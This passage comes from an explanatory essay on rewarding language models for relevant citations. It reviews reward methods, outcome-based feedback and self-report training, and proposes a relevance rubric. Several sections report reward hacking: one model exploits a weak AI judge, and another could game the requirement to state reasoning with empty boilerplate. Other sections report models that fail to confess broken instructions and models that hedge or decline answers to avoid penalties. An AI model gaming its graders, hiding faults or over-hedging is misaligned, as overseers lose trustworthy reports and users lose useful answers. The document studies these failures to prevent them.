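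*SelfCite* measures whether a source influenced what the model wrote, not whether it supports the claim. Suppose a model writes "It probably is" because the mood study is in its context. Removing the study would make that sentence less likely, so the tangential citation would get a high reward. The method should help with citations added to claims the model would have made anyway. It does little when an irrelevant study leads the model to a wrong conclusion.

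### Newer rewards and chains of evidence

Several newer projects train models to write long, researched answers. In *DR Tulu* (2025), an AI judge gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 according to how well the cited text supports it. A claim with no citation gets 0 if the judge decides it needed one, so "It probably is" would probably lose credit. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), 60% of the citation reward depends on how well citations support claims and 40% on their format. The judge is told to give no credit when a statement is "largely unrelated" to the cited text. That should deny credit for an irrelevant study cited directly for the conclusion, but the three findings would still pass.

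*MedAgent-R1* (2026) uses stricter rules for medical questions. The model gets credit for a correct answer only if the citations for each claim support that claim. Because every claim has to meet a minimum, the model can't make up for one bad citation with several good ones.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model without an AI judge, using 350 passages from published papers, each with a citation removed. The model searches for the missing source and earns a reward for finding the one the author cited. This might teach a model what relevant sources look like, since authors usually cite a paper for a reason. But authors also misuse papers, and the model would learn from those citations too.

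*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) comes closest to penalising tangential evidence. It uses artificial questions that can be answered only by combining several facts, for example by identifying a person from a clue and then finding out something about that person. The reward depends on three checks: whether the model identified each hidden person or thing, whether its citations support the facts about them, and whether the supported facts form a chain leading to the final answer. A well-cited fact that doesn't connect to the answer would fail the third check.

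The cold-shower answer might still pass a check like this. Cold water raises noradrenaline, noradrenaline affects attention, and flexible attention sounds like creativity, so each finding shares a subject with the next. A shared name is usually enough to connect two facts in a puzzle about identities, but in science each step also depends on whether an effect carries over, for example from a drug to a cold bath or from rats to people.

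### Feedback after the consequences

A rater who sees how a decision turned out doesn't have to judge the evidence behind it. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues largely fixed their shopping assistant by showing raters outcomes simulated by a language model. They used 10,000 training examples for each of three tasks: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Even if the simulation is imperfect, the assistant can't earn a better rating by making the outcome sound good, as long as the simulation doesn't use the assistant's answer to predict the outcome.

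A study with 200 people also tested the trained shopping assistants. Participants had to find a product with a particular feature. They talked to one of two assistants and rated that assistant before and after learning whether their purchase had the feature.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
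| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned the outcome. This is strong evidence that people can approve of bad advice before they see its results, although the study used only ten shopping scenarios and answers the models had written in advance. Training had a small effect on a separate test of sycophancy, where the rate was 68.5% before training, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on later ones.

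This method can correct tangential citations only when relying on them leads to a visibly bad result. Someone who buys a supplement because of an irrelevant study may find out that it doesn't work, but someone who takes cold showers to become more creative will rarely learn whether they helped. A simulator can't supply a result that nobody has measured. To address such cases, the software could show raters what each study tested before they vote, just as *RLHS* shows them what the customer bought.

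### Training models to report their own faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers the user and then, on request, writes a separate report on that answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, states whether it met them, and notes any doubtful judgement calls. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

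OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. That figure appears to be a percentage of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the percentage of faults it failed to admit would be higher. OpenAI describes the work as an early proof of concept and points out that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

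Whether a model can confess to a tangential citation depends largely on whether it noticed the problem. If "support the conclusion with relevant evidence" were one of the listed goals, a model that knew the three studies were irrelevant could admit to missing that goal, but one that thought they were relevant would have nothing to confess. OpenAI found that almost all the missed faults came from this kind of confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake.

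Confessions may also be unreliable if training doesn't reward them. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had already learned to say when it had failed and trained it to solve arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. They repeated the same procedure 20 times. The resulting 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures.

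In a further test, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding but not the goal of the training. Admission rates across six such runs still ranged from 19% to 85%. Behaviour that doesn't affect the reward can evidently vary widely by chance. Careful citation may vary in the same way, so a developer who measures it in one version of a model shouldn't assume the next version will match.

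Explicit rules seem to help. Feng and colleagues taught a model the phrase "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to use it, and how often the model used it after training ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, 19 of the 20 versions still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Using a polite phrase is far simpler than judging evidence, but this result is a reason to give models a specific rule about relevance rather than just hope they will cite well.

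### A proposed rubric for relevance

None of these methods directly scores how well each finding supports an answer's overall conclusion. The following rubric is a proposal for doing so, and nobody seems to have tested it. It borrows the four comparisons that GRADE panels use to judge indirect evidence and adds a requirement that the answer state its reasoning. For each answer, a rater would:

1. Write down the main conclusion, even if the answer only implies it, and note how confident it sounds.
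2. List the findings that the answer offers as support, leaving out any that it clearly labels as background or as an untested analogy.
3. Compare the population, intervention, comparison and outcome in each finding with those in the conclusion.
4. Look for a sentence that states the *inferential step*, meaning what has to be true for the finding to support the conclusion. If it is missing, write it and mark the answer down.
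5. Score each finding from 0 to 1, and check whether the conclusion is more or less confident than the findings justify.

| Score | Standard | Example for cold showers and creativity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The finding matches the conclusion in all four respects, or differs only in ways that are unlikely to matter | A randomised trial in which adults took daily cold showers and then did creative tasks |
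| 0.5 | There is an important mismatch, but the answer gives good evidence for the inferential step | A trial of cold-water swimming and creativity, with evidence that showers have similar effects |
| 0.2 | The inferential step is plausible, but the answer gives no evidence for it | The mood study |
| 0 | There is no good reason to accept the inferential step, or there is evidence against it | The rat experiment or the rise in noradrenaline |

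The cold-shower answer would score 0, 0 and 0.2, and would lose more marks for leaving out all three inferential steps and for the word "probably". An answer that used the same mood study but stated the inferential step could do much better: "Nobody seems to have tested this. One small study found that people felt better after a cold bath, which would matter only if that kind of mood change also makes people more creative."

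Most raters won't know how a study was done, and looking it up for every answer would be slow. Someone could instead prepare a short card for each paper listing its population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Raters could reuse the card whenever a model cited that paper, and experts could check the cards for the papers that models cite most. The developer could also set a minimum for each claim, as *MedAgent-R1* does, so that one good study couldn't make up for several irrelevant ones.

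### Disagreement between raters

Relevance is a matter of degree, and experts disagree about it. One rater might score the mood study's relevance at 0.4 and another at 0, so a model trained on such scores would partly learn the raters' personal views.

Training can use comparisons instead of exact scores. Raters could compare two versions of an answer that differ only in the study cited, and they would probably agree more often about which study is better than about how good each one is. Developers could also leave out pairs in which the two studies are about equally relevant, much as Chen and colleagues, in one of their experiments, trained only on pairs of answers whose precision differed by more than 0.1. Menick and colleagues kept only raters who had agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of test cases. That made their data more consistent, but the model also learned the researchers'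 idea of a good answer. For disputed kinds of evidence, such as animal studies, a developer should publish the standard it chose so that others can challenge it.

### Fooling the judge

Human raters are expensive, so an AI judge would probably do most of the scoring, and the model could learn to exploit its weaknesses. This happened when OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to train a model. The weak judge rated the model's answers as increasingly accurate, but a stronger judge rated them as increasingly inaccurate. The model's confessions, in which it reported its own failings, became more honest during the same training, even though the weak judge scored them too. Asking a model to report weak evidence may therefore keep working after it has learned to exploit the reward for its answers.

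Telling AI judges to consider relevance may have little effect. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence to their judges' instructions to counter the preference for long answers, each judge made the same choice as before in at least 97% of cases, although two of the four had strongly favoured longer answers. It would probably help more to give judges the study cards and have them fill in each comparison before giving a score. Developers should also evaluate the trained model with a different judge, as Chen and colleagues did, and have experts check a sample.

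A model could learn to game the requirement to state the inferential step. It could write "this matters because attention and creativity share common mechanisms" after any study of attention, and the judge might reward the sentence for sounding like an argument. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a related failure, in which training a model to rely more on its written reasoning didn't make that reasoning more faithful. One explanation given is that the model could increase its reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, regardless of its content.

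A swap test could show whether a judge is rewarding an answer's wording instead of the evidence it cites. Researchers would replace the cited finding with an unrelated one, adjust the linking sentence to fit, and have the judge score the answer again. If the score hardly changed, the judge was responding to the wording, and the developer could subtract the second score from the first to remove that part of the reward. Khan and Bhuyan used a similar control, subtracting how often a model would have cited a passage without the added words. The swap test wouldn't catch a plausible but false link, so someone would still have to check the linking claims against research.

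### Analogies and constant hedging

Strict scoring could also discourage useful ideas. Franklin's comparison of lightning with electric sparks would have scored poorly as proof, and a model might learn never to mention a loosely related finding that suggests a good experiment. To avoid this, the rubric scores only findings that an answer offers as support. A model could then learn to call every finding an analogy while still giving the impression that it supports the claim, so raters would have to judge what the whole answer implies.

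Constant hedging is probably the more serious danger, because "nobody knows" is an easy way to avoid citing bad evidence. Existing methods have had similar drawbacks. The share of GopherCite's answers to factual questions that were plausible and supported rose from 80% to 90% when it declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about. When Huang and colleagues rewarded citations without rewarding correct answers, citations improved on two of the three datasets, but the models gave fewer of the expected answers on all three. On the dataset where answers were lists, the share of expected answers they gave fell from 17.5% to 12.6%.

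The training questions need to include many that have good direct evidence, so that a model that hedges on everything scores about as badly as one that is always confident. If someone asks whether warfarin increases bleeding, "nobody knows" is wrong and should score 0. The reward should also credit useful indirect evidence, such as the warfarin trials that informed advice for dialysis patients.

Even if this worked, people might like the new answers less. Developers usually measure this by asking people or AI judges which of two answers they prefer, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-4o. But visitors to Search Arena tended to prefer answers with more irrelevant citations, so a fall in preference could just mean that the model had stopped using such citations. To tell whether the answers had become less useful, a developer would have to show voters what each study tested before they chose.
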